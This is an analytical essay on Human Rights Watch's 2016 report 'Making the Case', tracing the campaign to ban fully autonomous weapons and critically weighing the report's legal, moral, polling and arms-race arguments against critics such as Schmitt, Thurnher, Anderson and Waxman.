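# Human Rights Watch's 2016 report "Making the Case" and its call to ban killer robots in advance

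## From the first call for a ban to the 2016 report, 2012 to 2016

Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* is a 49-page argument for a treaty against "killer robots", weapons that would choose and attack targets without a person in control. Human Rights Watch, an international organisation that investigates abuses and lobbies governments, published it on 9 December 2016 with the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School, where law students work on litigation and treaty campaigns. Diplomats were due to meet in Geneva three days later to decide what, if anything, to do about such weapons. *Making the Case* answers, one at a time, 16 objections that critics had raised or might raise against a ban.

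Bonnie Docherty, the lead writer and editor, worked for both publishers, as a senior researcher in Human Rights Watch's arms division and as a senior instructor at the clinic. Three clinic students, Joseph Crupi, Anna Khalfaoui and Lan Mei, made major contributions to the research and writing. Mary Wareham, one of the editors, also coordinated the international campaign for a ban. "Making the Case" is therefore best read as a brief for one side, written by people who had been arguing for a ban for four years.

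The authors made three recommendations to states:

- conclude a binding treaty under which no member may develop, make or use fully autonomous weapons;
- write the same prohibition into their own law or policy at home;
- open formal talks under the Convention on Conventional Weapons (CCW), beginning with a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), with a ban as the ultimate aim.

Only the third was something the Geneva meeting could settle that week.

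### What the authors wanted to ban

*Making the Case* defines a fully autonomous weapon as one that would select and engage targets "without meaningful human control over individual attacks". According to the report, no such weapon existed yet. Many existing weapons come close, and an earlier Human Rights Watch briefing paper, *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), gives the clearest account of what separates them from fully autonomous weapons.

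The paper classifies weapons by the human's role in the "loop" of choosing a target and firing. An armed drone has a human "in the loop" because a remote operator picks the target and gives the command to fire. A weapon has a human "on the loop" if it can pick targets and fire by itself while an operator watches and can call off the attack. A weapon with the human "out of the loop" picks targets and fires without any human input. Human Rights Watch counted this last type as fully autonomous, along with any on-the-loop weapon whose supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop.

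The proposed ban does not cover automatic defence systems such as Israel's Iron Dome and the American Phalanx gun, which detect incoming rockets or missiles and respond to destroy them. Human Rights Watch exempted these systems because they follow a pre-programmed sequence in a structured setting, and because they defend against objects rather than hunt people. But the boundary is blurry. Even "Making the Case" puts automation and autonomy on one spectrum, and the 2013 paper asks the Pentagon whether one operator supervising a dozen on-the-loop weapons would be exercising enough judgment. Anyone who wants to ban weapons with only nominal supervision has to answer the same question.

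Human Rights Watch added "meaningful human control" to its definition of killer robots gradually. In 2012 and 2013 it wrote of weapons that fire "without human intervention". By May 2014 the phrase was "without meaningful human involvement", and by 2016 the test was meaningful control over each attack. This test is stricter because someone who launches a weapon has intervened, in a sense, but may have no control over what it hits an hour later.

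The debate involves international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, and the CCW, a narrower UN treaty that restricts particular weapons through added protocols. Humanitarian law's rule of distinction requires attackers to tell lawful military targets from civilians and from soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Its rule of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. CCW members used the treaty in 1995 to ban blinding laser weapons before any army had deployed them, which is why campaigners turned to it again. The members hold a review conference about every five years and decide by consensus, so one member can block a proposal.

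### From *Losing Humanity* to the Geneva meetings

Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic first called for a ban on 19 November 2012, in a 50-page report titled *Losing Humanity: The Case Against Killer Robots*. The report already contained most of the arguments they would make later. In the accompanying release, Human Rights Watch said that fully autonomous weapons could not adequately tell soldiers from civilians, could not weigh proportionality, would feel no compassion and would leave nobody legally answerable for the harm they did. It also said that replacing troops with machines might make it easier to go to war. According to the release, "many experts" thought full autonomy was 20 to 30 years away, and some expected it sooner.

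Two days later the Pentagon issued the first public policy by any country on such weapons, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually cited as Directive 3000.09. Its general standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three kinds of weapon could go through ordinary approval:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that a human has selected;
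- human-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and vessels against sudden or massed attacks, provided they do not select people as targets;
- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, to equipment.

Anything else, including an autonomous weapon that kills, had to pass a special review twice, once before formal development began and once before troops received the weapon. Each time, two under secretaries of defense and the country's top military officer, who chairs the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had to approve it. If the military need was urgent, the deputy secretary could waive most of the conditions, but not the legal review.

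Human Rights Watch called the Defense Department's directive "in effect a moratorium", though it listed the waivers as loopholes. The physicist Mark Gubrud, writing for a scientists' group that also wanted a ban, said in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) that the directive appeared "at first glance a stony rejection" of the call for one. Gubrud's reading fits the text better. The policy section does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, and senior officials could approve them through a demanding process. The department revised the policy in January 2023, but Human Rights Watch (2023) judged that the revision did not radically change it.

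The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of nongovernmental organisations, began work in London on 23 April 2013 with Human Rights Watch as its first coordinator. Human Rights Watch (2013) noted at the launch that several members had helped to win the bans on antipersonnel landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers. They copied the model of those earlier campaigns, a coalition with one simple demand and contacts in many capitals.

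The UN took up the subject that same spring through Christof Heyns, its special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, an independent expert who reported to the Human Rights Council. Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, wrote about "lethal autonomous robotics", weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. UN News reported in *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots* that he wanted every state to declare a national moratorium on producing, acquiring, deploying and using these weapons until there was an agreed framework for them. States debated his report on 30 May 2013. This was their first discussion of the subject in any international forum, according to *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (2013)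 by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons law. Heyns had not asked for a ban in his report, but by February 2016 he was calling for one.

The debate moved beyond the Human Rights Council in November 2013, when the 117 states then party to the CCW agreed to hold a meeting of experts the following May, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, a 2014 report on the weapons and human rights law. Diplomats there called the weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. The move to the CCW brought the major military powers into the discussions and meant that decisions required consensus. It also narrowed the subject to war, because the CCW is a humanitarian law treaty and does not cover police use of force.

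Three informal meetings followed, in May 2014, April 2015 and April 2016. Delegates heard experts and stated positions, but they had no mandate to negotiate. At the third, held from 11 to 15 April and chaired by the German ambassador Michael Biontino, participants could also agree by consensus on recommendations for the review conference that December, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. They recommended that the conference consider creating a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). By early September, when states met to prepare for the conference, the disarmament monitor Reaching Critical Will found widespread support for the idea.

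Campaigners cared about the change of committee because, as Human Rights Watch (2016) argued, a formal group would create the expectation of an outcome and so compel countries to move beyond talk. They were well placed to achieve this narrow aim, and the conference created the group on 16 December. A ban was much further off. Fourteen states had called for one by November 2016, including Algeria, Chile, Cuba, Egypt, Mexico, Pakistan and the Holy See. None of the 14 was among the six CCW members that Human Rights Watch named as developing weapons with increasing autonomy: the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Israel, Russia and South Korea. There was some support inside the United States, where nine House Democrats wrote to the secretaries of defense and state on 8 December. They proposed a CCW protocol that would require meaningful human control over each individual attack, according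 to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Making the Case for Action*.

### Twelve claims become sixteen contentions

Docherty and her colleagues worked from an earlier paper, *Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots* (2014), which Human Rights Watch and IHRC, the Harvard clinic, released just before the first CCW expert meeting. *Advancing the Debate* answers 12 claims by critics of a ban. The 2016 report uses the same format with new labels. Each entry opens with a "contention", a sentence stating the critics' objection, followed by a "rebuttal" of a sentence or two and an "analysis" that runs from a few paragraphs to several pages. The report is based on desk research using academic articles, diplomatic statements, opinion surveys, UN reports and legal texts.

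In 2014 the claims formed a single list. "Making the Case" sorted them in 2016 into two chapters, one on the dangers of the weapons and one on the ban, with two groups of claims in each.

| Group in 2016 | Contention, in brief | Claim in 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal dangers | 1. The weapons could come to obey distinction and proportionality | 2 |
| | 2. Armies could use them only where they would be lawful | 3 |
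| | 3. Accountability matters little, or existing law can handle it | 6 |
| | 4. The Martens Clause would not restrict them | 7 |
| | 5. Humanitarian law is the only relevant law | New |
| Non-legal dangers | 6. Moral concerns are irrelevant or soluble | New |
| | 7. Machines would be free of harmful emotions | 5 |
| | 8. A ban would forfeit military advantages | 9 |
| Advantages of a ban | 9. Existing humanitarian law is enough | 1 |
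| | 10. Legal reviews of new weapons are enough | New |
| | 11. Regulation would work better than a ban | 10 |
| | 12. Human control at design and deployment is enough | New |
| Timeliness and feasibility | 13. A ban is premature | 8 |
| | 14. States need a definition first | New |
| | 15. A ban would hold back useful technology | 12 |
| | 16. A ban is unrealistic and would not work | 11 |

(The Martens Clause, in contention 4, is a treaty provision that keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule covers a case.)

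"Making the Case" kept 11 of the 12 claims from 2014, often with whole paragraphs almost unchanged. In 2014 Human Rights Watch had taken the opposing arguments mainly from published work, above all by the military lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher and the law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman. It explains the 2016 additions only by "new issues" that had surfaced since then, but the footnotes suggest that many came from the meetings in Geneva.

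The link is clearest for weapons reviews. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful to use. Invited experts told the CCW meetings in 2015 and 2016 that such reviews were the right way to deal with autonomous weapons. In April 2016 the United States proposed that CCW members write a non-binding document describing a comprehensive review process. This was a serious threat to campaigners because it would have let states end the talks with a respectable outcome but no treaty.

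Contention 12 grew out of what looked like a success, when at least 26 states told the April 2016 meeting that there must be some human control over weapons. This left open when humans had to exercise that control. Some participants in the wider debate held that careful design and a responsible decision to deploy were enough. On that view, a state could endorse human control and still field a weapon that picks its own targets. The demand for a definition also came from delegations, with at least 16 states raising it over the three meetings. In April 2016, Israel and Turkey both cited the lack of an agreed definition as a reason against moving to a ban.

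The moral argument is less clearly new. The 2014 paper had already included it, in a paragraph of the reply on military benefits, but by 2016 more governments were making it. At least 16 states raised ethical concerns across the three meetings, and in 2015 the Holy See submitted a paper devoted to the ethics of the weapons. "Making the Case" gave the argument its own entry.

Human rights law is the exception, because *Making the Case* quotes no critic who holds that humanitarian law is the only law that matters. Human Rights Watch complained instead that states had mostly ignored the weapons' likely use outside war, for instance by police, a subject it had covered in *Shaking the Foundations* in May 2014. It presented this gap in the diplomatic talks as an objection so that it could answer it.

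The claim that Human Rights Watch and IHRC dropped in 2016 concerned precautions. Humanitarian law obliges armed forces to take all feasible precautions, in choosing their weapons and methods, to minimise harm to civilians. Schmitt had argued that a commander could therefore lawfully use an autonomous weapon only to gain objectives that no other available system could attain with less harm to civilians. In 2014 Human Rights Watch and IHRC replied that this assumes users will obey the law, when some have little respect for it and others might be tempted to break it in dire circumstances. The reply is true, but it does not refute Schmitt's legal point, and the same objection applies to any rule, including a ban. The two organisations gave no reason for the cut. The 2016 report still raises the worry about temptation under contentions 2 and 11, which concern what happens once the weapons are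 in arsenals.

The authors' demands also changed. In 2014 they asked for national moratoria and for a group of governmental experts (GGE) to start work in 2015, but states held two more informal meetings instead. The authors also described Heyns's moratoria and the Pentagon directive in 2014 as possible first steps towards a ban. They left those passages out of the 2016 report and asked governments for outright national prohibitions.

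## December 2016: why the report says the weapons are dangerous

The first eight contentions in *Making the Case* concern the weapons themselves. Some of Human Rights Watch's answers are predictions about how the weapons would perform, for instance that they would mistake civilians for fighters. Those answers would be much weaker if a machine obeyed the law better than soldiers do, but the answers about blame, morality and arms races would largely still hold. This difference matters more in 2026 than it did in 2016 because AI has improved so much.

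### Could a machine obey the laws of war?

Under contention 1, critics say autonomous weapons could eventually comply with the rules of distinction and proportionality. On distinction, Human Rights Watch replied that better sensors would not be enough. Fighters often hide among civilians, so an attacker has to judge what a person intends from clues such as tone of voice, facial expression and body language. Human Rights Watch argued that humans can do this because they can identify with other humans, but that machines, "which must be programmed in advance", could not understand behaviour that nobody had foreseen.

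The military lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher had already answered an earlier version of this argument in *Out of the Loop* (2013). They pointed out that human-operated weapons, such as the US Navy's Phoenix missile with its range of more than 100 nautical miles, often strike without anyone reading the target's intentions. People who do look closely also make mistakes. In 1994 American F-15 pilots made a close visual pass over two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that they thought was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. Schmitt and Thurnher concluded that the law may not require more of an autonomous weapon than of a human-operated one. That standard is fair, but their examples all involve aircraft,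 and they conceded that software for recognising gestures and intent was still at an early stage. Human Rights Watch was more worried about a person on the ground who may be trying to surrender.

The claim about programming is now outdated. Developers of modern AI train a model on examples instead of writing a rule for every situation, and the model then handles inputs that nobody anticipated. By 2026 general-purpose models could describe an unfamiliar scene or work out from context what a speaker wanted. Human Rights Watch acknowledged in 2016, under contention 12, that weapons might rely on "dynamic learning processes", and treated this as a reason to distrust them. That is now the better argument, because nobody can be sure how a trained machine will respond to something unforeseen.

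Evidence from war is harder to interpret. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) cites reports that AI-enabled target selection helped the United States hit an unprecedented number of targets in Iran in 2026, along with reports of civilian casualties. A high rate of strikes is weak evidence of accuracy, and a casualty count does not separate the software's errors from its users' errors. Neither shows whether a machine could recognise a surrender in a crowded street.

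Both sides agree that proportionality is harder for a machine than distinction. The usual test is whether a "reasonable military commander" would have launched the attack, given the expected civilian harm and military advantage. Schmitt and Thurnher thought software could estimate the harm, since armed forces already use a standard method that accounts for the weapon's precision and blast, the construction of nearby buildings and the chance that civilians are inside. Military advantage depends more on context, since destroying a tank that is firing on friendly troops is worth more than destroying one far from the front. They doubted that machines would soon be able to assess this on their own, so they proposed that humans set limits beforehand. A commander might set a limit of one civilian death per enemy tank, adjust it remotely as the battle changed, or not send the weapon at all.

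Human Rights Watch rejected this solution, arguing that proportionality depends on the circumstances at the moment of the strike, which can change after launch. It said a commander deciding earlier would be relying on a manufacturer's prediction of what the weapon would do. Schmitt and Thurnher argue that making the human judgment earlier does not make it unlawful. In their view, whoever launches the weapon must weigh what it can do and where it is going, and remains responsible for the result.

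Who is right depends on the mission. A commander can make a sound judgment about a weapon that will search an empty stretch of desert for ten minutes, but the same judgment is of little use for one that roams a city for days. Designers were already planning for long missions in 2013. Schmitt and Thurnher mention an American design for a submarine-hunting vessel that could stay at sea for 90 days, although at first it would need human approval to attack.

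In contention 2, critics of a ban suggest limiting the weapons to short missions in empty places, such as deserts or the deep sea, or to intercepting rockets. Human Rights Watch replied that armies would use them elsewhere too. Defenders of cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area, had also cited isolated desert targets, and armies then used the munitions in populated parts of Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. This is good evidence of how armies behave, but it does not make an attack in the desert unlawful, and the worry about wider use would fade if the weapons could also be used lawfully in cities.

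Contention 5 moves from war to policing, where human rights law sets a stricter standard. Police may kill only when it is necessary to protect life, as a last resort and in proportion to the threat. Human Rights Watch argued that nobody could program a robot for every policing encounter, so it might kill arbitrarily and violate the right to life. This repeats the argument about judgment from contention 1, and it would also fail if a machine could meet the stricter standard. The report's other human rights objections, about dignity and the right to a remedy, depend on its moral and accountability arguments.

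In contention 7, critics say that machines would be free of the fear and anger that lead soldiers to commit atrocities. Human Rights Watch accepted that this had "some merit" but answered that compassion and a natural resistance to killing also hold soldiers back. A footnote cites S.L.A. Marshall, a US Army historian who reported that usually only 15 to 20% of American troops in the Second World War would fire at the enemy. This figure is weak evidence. Historians, notably Roger Spiller, have challenged it because Marshall left little trace of the systematic data collection he said it was based on. The footnote also cites soldiers in the American Civil War who loaded their rifles repeatedly without firing, and nineteenth-century French troops who shot into the air. Even if all of this is right, it concerns reluctance to shoot enemy soldiers, and Human Rights Watch only assumes that reluctance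 to shoot civilians is greater.

Schmitt and Thurnher point to Rwanda, the Balkans and Darfur as places where unchecked emotion led to horrendous suffering. Soldiers have shown both restraint and cruelty, so we can't tell from the historical record which of the two machines would remove more of. Human Rights Watch has a stronger argument about dictators, who must worry that their troops will refuse to fire on a crowd. A machine built to obey the law might also refuse, but its owner could change the software to make it fire.

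### Who would answer for an unlawful killing?

The report disputes Contention 3, that accountability matters little or that existing law can handle it. Suppose a commander sends an autonomous aircraft to destroy tanks on a road. The aircraft has passed its tests but meets conditions the tests did not cover, mistakes a line of buses for military vehicles and kills 40 civilians. Human Rights Watch's analysis implies that nobody would be held responsible.

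The aircraft cannot be guilty, because a crime requires a state of mind as well as an act. International courts also try only natural persons, and punishing a machine is pointless when it cannot suffer. The commander neither ordered nor intended an attack on buses, so is not directly guilty either. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, superiors are answerable for subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine fits this case badly because the aircraft has committed no crime in the legal sense, the commander had no reason to expect the attack, and there may have been no time or radio link to stop it.

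The programmer and the manufacturer escape criminal liability because they did not intend or foresee the killings. The families could sue them, but they would need to pay for lawyers and technical experts and would have trouble proving that the aircraft was defective. American law also shields the government from most such suits, and it shields contractors who followed the military's specifications without deliberately misleading it. A no-fault fund, like those for people injured by vaccines, could pay the families without proof of a defect, but Human Rights Watch doubted that many governments would create one, and such a fund would not assign blame.

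Schmitt and Thurnher call the accountability gap a false premise, since a human always decides how to program the weapon and when to launch it. An operator who sends a weapon that cannot tell civilians from combatants into an area where they mix commits the war crime of indiscriminate attack, as do superiors who order the attack, or who know of it and do nothing. This argument covers reckless use but not the case of the buses, where the commander had good grounds to trust the aircraft. Ordinary missiles also malfunction and kill people without anyone committing a crime, so the gap Human Rights Watch found is real but not new. Autonomy would widen it, and how far depends on how often the weapons fail in ways that no one could foresee.

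The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman went further. In a passage that Human Rights Watch quotes, they warned against giving up "real-world gains" in reduced harm just to make sure that someone can be blamed whenever things go wrong. "Making the Case" answers that accountability is a legal duty, deters future violations and gives victims redress. Deterrence is the weakest of these answers. If machines did kill fewer civilians overall, that lower total would already include any harm from weaker deterrence. Redress is a stronger answer, because a lower total does nothing for the people who are still harmed. The accountability argument would therefore still hold for machines that obeyed the law, but it would apply to fewer deaths.

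### The Martens Clause and public opinion

Contention 4 is that the Martens Clause, which appeals to humanity and public conscience, would not restrict the weapons. Schmitt and Thurnher see the clause as a failsafe for gaps in the law, and think modern treaties and custom have left very few. They consider the chance that a weapon would violate only this clause "exceptionally low".

Human Rights Watch replied that the existing rules cover autonomous weapons only in general terms, which leaves a gap. It then offered two readings of the Martens Clause. The bolder reading treats humanity and public conscience as independent legal standards, so a weapon that conflicts with either is arguably unlawful. The more cautious reading treats them as guides to interpreting other rules where there is doubt. It is easier to defend but yields much less than a ban. Human Rights Watch could also point to the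 treaty on blinding lasers, whose supporters had invoked the clause.

*Making the Case* cites two polls as evidence of what the public conscience dictates. The Open Roboethics initiative's *The Ethics and Governance of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015) reported answers from 1,002 people in 54 countries. Of these, 56% opposed developing and using the weapons, and 67% wanted an international ban. The most common reason for rejecting them, given by 34% of respondents, was that humans should always make life-and-death decisions. These results can't be taken as world opinion. The poll averaged fewer than 19 people per country, and the organisers acknowledged in Robohub's *Global majority want autonomous weapons banned* that they had not collected a representative number of responses from every country.

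The American poll is better because it used a YouGov sample of 1,000 people matched to the population on age, race, income, party and other traits, with a margin of error of 3.6 points. The political scientist Charli Carpenter reported it in *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* (2013). Human Rights Watch wrote that 68% of respondents "with a view" opposed the weapons, which is accurate but makes opposition look larger by leaving out people who were unsure. Carpenter's own summary on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), gives 55% opposed, 26% in favour and 18% unsure. Many of the unsure leaned towards caution when she asked them to explain.

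The most striking figure, that 73% of active-duty military personnel were opposed, is probably the least reliable. Active-duty troops make up well under 1% of American adults, so a representative sample of 1,000 would include fewer than ten of them unless YouGov deliberately recruited more.

In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz then tested how firm such opinions were. In a survey experiment, he asked some Americans a plain question and gave others extra information, for example that the weapons would protect US troops or work better than the alternatives. Among those given no extra information, 48% were opposed, 38% were in favour and 15% were unsure. Support rose when he presented the weapons as more necessary. He concluded that opinion was "still malleable", so it was too early to say that the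 weapons violated the public conscience.

In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Carpenter objected that almost any leading question will change people's answers. None of Horowitz's scenarios had the robots malfunctioning or killing civilians. She also argued that conscience means what people think is right, but he had asked them to think about what was useful. Horowitz replied that some respondents had read that the weapons were no more effective than others, and that he had not tested a version in which they were less effective because her poll had already shown opposition. Carpenter is right that he mostly tested whether opinion would shift in one direction. His result still weakens the Martens argument, because public conscience should be firmer than an opinion that changes when people read a sentence about troop safety.

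Later polls have not resolved this. Amnesty International, a member of the campaign for a ban, publicised one in which majorities opposed the weapons in China (60%), Russia (59%), France (59%), Britain (54%) and the United States (52%). Two-thirds of opponents were most concerned that the weapons would cross a moral line. In January 2026 Jungherr and colleagues asked 9,000 people in nine countries how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. People in every country rated a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention as the least appropriate, but its average rating fell below the middle of the seven-point scale only in Britain, at 3.89. The question described a "defense system", which probably made it sound more acceptable, and the survey left out Russia, Israel, India and South Korea. The polls show consistent unease about machines that kill on their own, but not the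 general revulsion that the bolder reading of the clause seems to need.

### Is it wrong to let a machine decide?

Contention 6 is that moral concerns are irrelevant or that engineers could overcome them. The legal scholar Jack Beard took the first view, writing that the key issue is whether a weapon can comply with humanitarian law. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, took the second. He proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check attacks against ethical rules at the targeting and firing stages and block any that broke them. Human Rights Watch thought it extremely unlikely that anyone would ever design such a system. More fundamentally, it argued that even a working governor would not be enough, and gave three reasons.

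One of the report's arguments concerns human judgment. People can apply a broad principle to a particular case, feel compassion for the person in front of them, and bear some of the burden of killing, while a machine applies an algorithm. The argument is partly about results, and a software governor that made better decisions than soldiers would answer that part. The other part is that a decision to kill should come from someone who feels its weight, however good the outcome.

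"Making the Case" argues that killer robots would violate human dignity however well they performed. A machine cannot understand what a life is worth or what its loss means, so, on this argument, letting it choose who dies treats the victim as less than a person. Christof Heyns, the UN expert, had written in 2013 that if the weapons were morally unacceptable, no level of technical competence could justify using them. But an artillery shell does not understand the value of life either. Human Rights Watch would presumably answer that a person chose the shell's target. A person also chooses to launch an autonomous weapon, though, so the argument must explain how closely a human has to decide on each death. The report demands human control over individual attacks, but dignity alone does not explain why the line belongs exactly there.

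"Making the Case" gives moral agency as its third reason. It argues that only a being with consciousness, intentions and free will can be at fault, and that only a being that can be at fault should decide to take a life. Arkin had suggested that his software could make a robot an "autonomous moral agent", but he does not need that claim, because a governor could prevent unlawful attacks without being an agent of any kind, much as a safety catch prevents accidental shots. Because the governor need not be an agent, however well it worked, it would not answer the ethical objection that killing requires a responsible agent.

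### Speed and the arms race

Critics say in contention 8 that a ban would give up military advantages: precision, safety for troops, speed, lower cost, and the ability to fight without a communications link. Human Rights Watch replied that remotely operated drones already offer precision and keep troops out of danger, and that automatic systems can shoot down missiles quickly enough. It said less about communications, pointing out that nobody can override a weapon that is out of contact. That is true, but a weapon that needs no link still has an advantage wherever an enemy can jam radio signals.

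"Making the Case" replied mainly by describing what would happen once several countries had the weapons. Machines reacting to each other at high speed could escalate a conflict before anyone understood it, and a malfunction in one swarm could set off a massive attack and a response in kind. Fear of falling behind would push states to field weapons they had not properly tested. The report drew on an open letter published in July 2015 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology. More than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers had signed the letter, which warned that if any major military power pushed ahead, an arms race was "virtually inevitable". Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons need no rare materials, so they would become cheap and common, "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow".

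These dangers would remain even if every machine obeyed humanitarian law perfectly, because that law regulates how armies fight and does not stop them from fighting more often or faster. But Schmitt and Thurnher expected that combat might become too fast for human operators to keep up, and a state that expects its rivals to fight at that speed will want the weapons too. The arms-race argument therefore supports an agreement that the main military powers join, but gives a state little reason to hold back alone.

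## December 2016: why the report says only a ban will do

Even if the weapons are as dangerous as the first eight contentions suggest, governments could respond with something milder than a ban. In the second half of *Making the Case*, Human Rights Watch rejected four such options: relying on existing law, reviewing each new weapon, regulating how armies use them, and requiring human control only when people design and deploy them. It then argued that a ban was urgent and achievable. This argument by elimination works only if every alternative fails and the ban does not fail for the same reasons.

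### Existing law and weapons reviews

Contention 9 is that humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. Anderson and Waxman (2017) make the fullest case for this in *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law*. They point out that the law governs every weapon and only a few types, such as chemical weapons, have their own treaties. A weapon is unlawful in itself if it is indiscriminate by nature, if it causes soldiers unnecessary suffering, or if nobody can control its effects, as with a virus. In their view, autonomy alone breaks none of these rules, and anyone who uses a lawful weapon must still obey distinction and proportionality. They ask what has gone wrong with this system to justify a new one.

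Human Rights Watch replied that humanitarian law mostly governs how weapons are used. A treaty could also forbid developing and producing killer robots, which would help keep them away from governments and armed groups that ignore the rules. It could make the law clearer, create a stigma that influences even countries outside the treaty, and require states to hold violators responsible.

The argument about clarity has a good precedent. *Precedent for Preemption*, Human Rights Watch's 2015 paper for CCW delegates, says that in 1994 Sweden believed blinding lasers were already unlawful but still proposed a treaty to settle other states' doubts. Yet all of these arguments support a new treaty, which need not be a ban. A treaty that regulated the weapons could also restrict development, forbid certain sales and assign responsibility.

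Contention 10 is that states can rely on their own legal reviews of new weapons. Human Rights Watch, citing a briefing by the campaign group Article 36 (2016), wrote that fewer than 30 states were known to conduct them. Vincent Boulanin of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, said fewer than 20 had a formal procedure. No state had disclosed a review that rejected a weapon, and Human Rights Watch knew of no failed review that had stopped one.

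In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2013 paper that Human Rights Watch cites repeatedly, Anderson and Waxman wrote that Pentagon lawyers had turned down blinding lasers in the 1990s and, reportedly, some cyber weapons more recently. The United States had already invested in blinding lasers, and the Pentagon announced its new policy on them shortly before the 1995 treaty conference, while campaigners were pressing for a ban. The laser example therefore does not show whether a review would stop a weapon without outside pressure.

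Reviews also cover only whether a weapon would be lawful in war, leaving out policing, ethics and, as India complained in 2015, the effect on international security. Autonomy makes reviews harder because reviewers must examine software as well as hardware. Anderson (2016), in *Why the Hurry to Regulate Autonomous Weapon Systems-but Not Cyber-Weapons?*, answered that lawyers could adapt by joining the design process at the start and using engineers' measures of reliability. That would deal with the technical difficulty, but other countries would still gain little assurance from a careful review that nobody outside the ministry sees.

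The same secrecy in weapons development would also weaken a ban, and Human Rights Watch did not propose inspections. Governments would still need reviews to work out whether a particular weapon fell under the ban. Article 36's *Evaluating ‘meaningful human control’ in weapon review processes* takes a more convincing position. It treats reviews as insufficient by themselves but important for carrying out a new legal duty to keep weapons under human control.

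### Regulation, gradual norms and human control

Many critics accepted that some new rules were needed but preferred regulation to a ban, a position the report lists as contention 11. Armin Krishnan, who wrote a book on killer robots, suggested allowing defensive autonomous weapons, heavily restricting offensive ones and banning a few types, such as self-replicating robots. In *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015), Lewis used as a model the 1996 CCW protocol that restricts the use of landmines, rather than the 1997 treaty that bans antipersonnel mines.

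Anderson and Waxman would start without a treaty. They agree with Human Rights Watch that waiting would be a mistake, because designs and expectations will soon be hard to change. But they expect weapons to become autonomous through many small improvements, with no clear moment at which the machine takes over, so they think rules have to develop alongside the engineering. The United States and its allies would work out standards for particular systems, share enough information to persuade others, and perhaps write a treaty once practice had converged.

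Early weapons would follow simple rules that are stricter than the law. A weapon might fight only other machines, operate only undersea, or hold its fire whenever it detected a person within a set distance of the target. Engineers, lawyers and commanders would settle practical questions such as the confidence level a machine must reach before it shoots. Anderson and Waxman doubt that diplomats can write rules this specific before the weapons exist, and they warn that early negotiations tend to lock governments into positions.

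Human Rights Watch answered that voluntary standards would not restrain governments under the pressure of war, and that armies would probably deploy the weapons before any norms had formed. It also thought that expecting militaries to be open about new technology was unrealistic. This last objection is the most damaging, because Anderson and Waxman themselves say that shared norms require shared information and that the US government is naturally inclined to secrecy.

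Binding regulation is harder to dismiss as an alternative to a ban. Human Rights Watch argued that troops would break limits on place or purpose in the heat of battle, and that repressive governments or armed groups could remove any safeguards in the software. It also claimed that a ban would be easier to enforce, because any use would be unlawful and nobody would have to check whether a strike had followed the rules. But an investigator would still have to find out whether a person had approved the strike, and the wreckage may not show that. The argument about misuse is stronger, because a government that owns autonomous weapons for use at sea could send them into a city, which it couldn't do if it owned none.

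The accountability gap is a much weaker reason to rule out regulation. If a treaty can make people answer for violations, as Human Rights Watch said under contention 9, a regulatory treaty can too. It could require a named commander to authorise each mission, make it a crime to launch outside the permitted area, and oblige the state to pay for any unlawful harm, whoever was at fault. The law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed a similar approach, with a framework convention on autonomous weapons and extra protocols on accountability and proliferation.

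Some of the gap would remain. Suppose a commander follows every rule and the weapon still destroys a line of buses. The state could compensate the families, but it would be unfair to punish the commander. Under a ban, launching the weapon would be an offence, so there would be someone to blame. This is a real advantage, but only where a state accepts the ban and is willing to prosecute its own officers. Human Rights Watch had doubted that many governments would agree to pay victims without proof of fault, but a government prepared to give up the weapons altogether would presumably find that easier to promise.

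Contention 12 is the critics' claim that people exercise enough control when they design a weapon and decide to deploy it, provided that it behaves predictably. Human Rights Watch replied that it would not behave predictably, because parts of a large program can interact in ways nobody has tested, and a weapon that learns or adapts may change its behaviour after it leaves the factory. Human Rights Watch therefore insisted on human control over each attack, so that a person could apply judgment to the situation and answer for the result.

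The argument from unpredictability is strong against a weapon that roams widely and learns as it operates. It is weaker against one with fixed software, a small search area and an hour's fuel, which may be more predictable than a tired pilot. Because weapons differ in how unpredictable they are, the argument supports limits on time, area and learning at least as well as it supports a ban.

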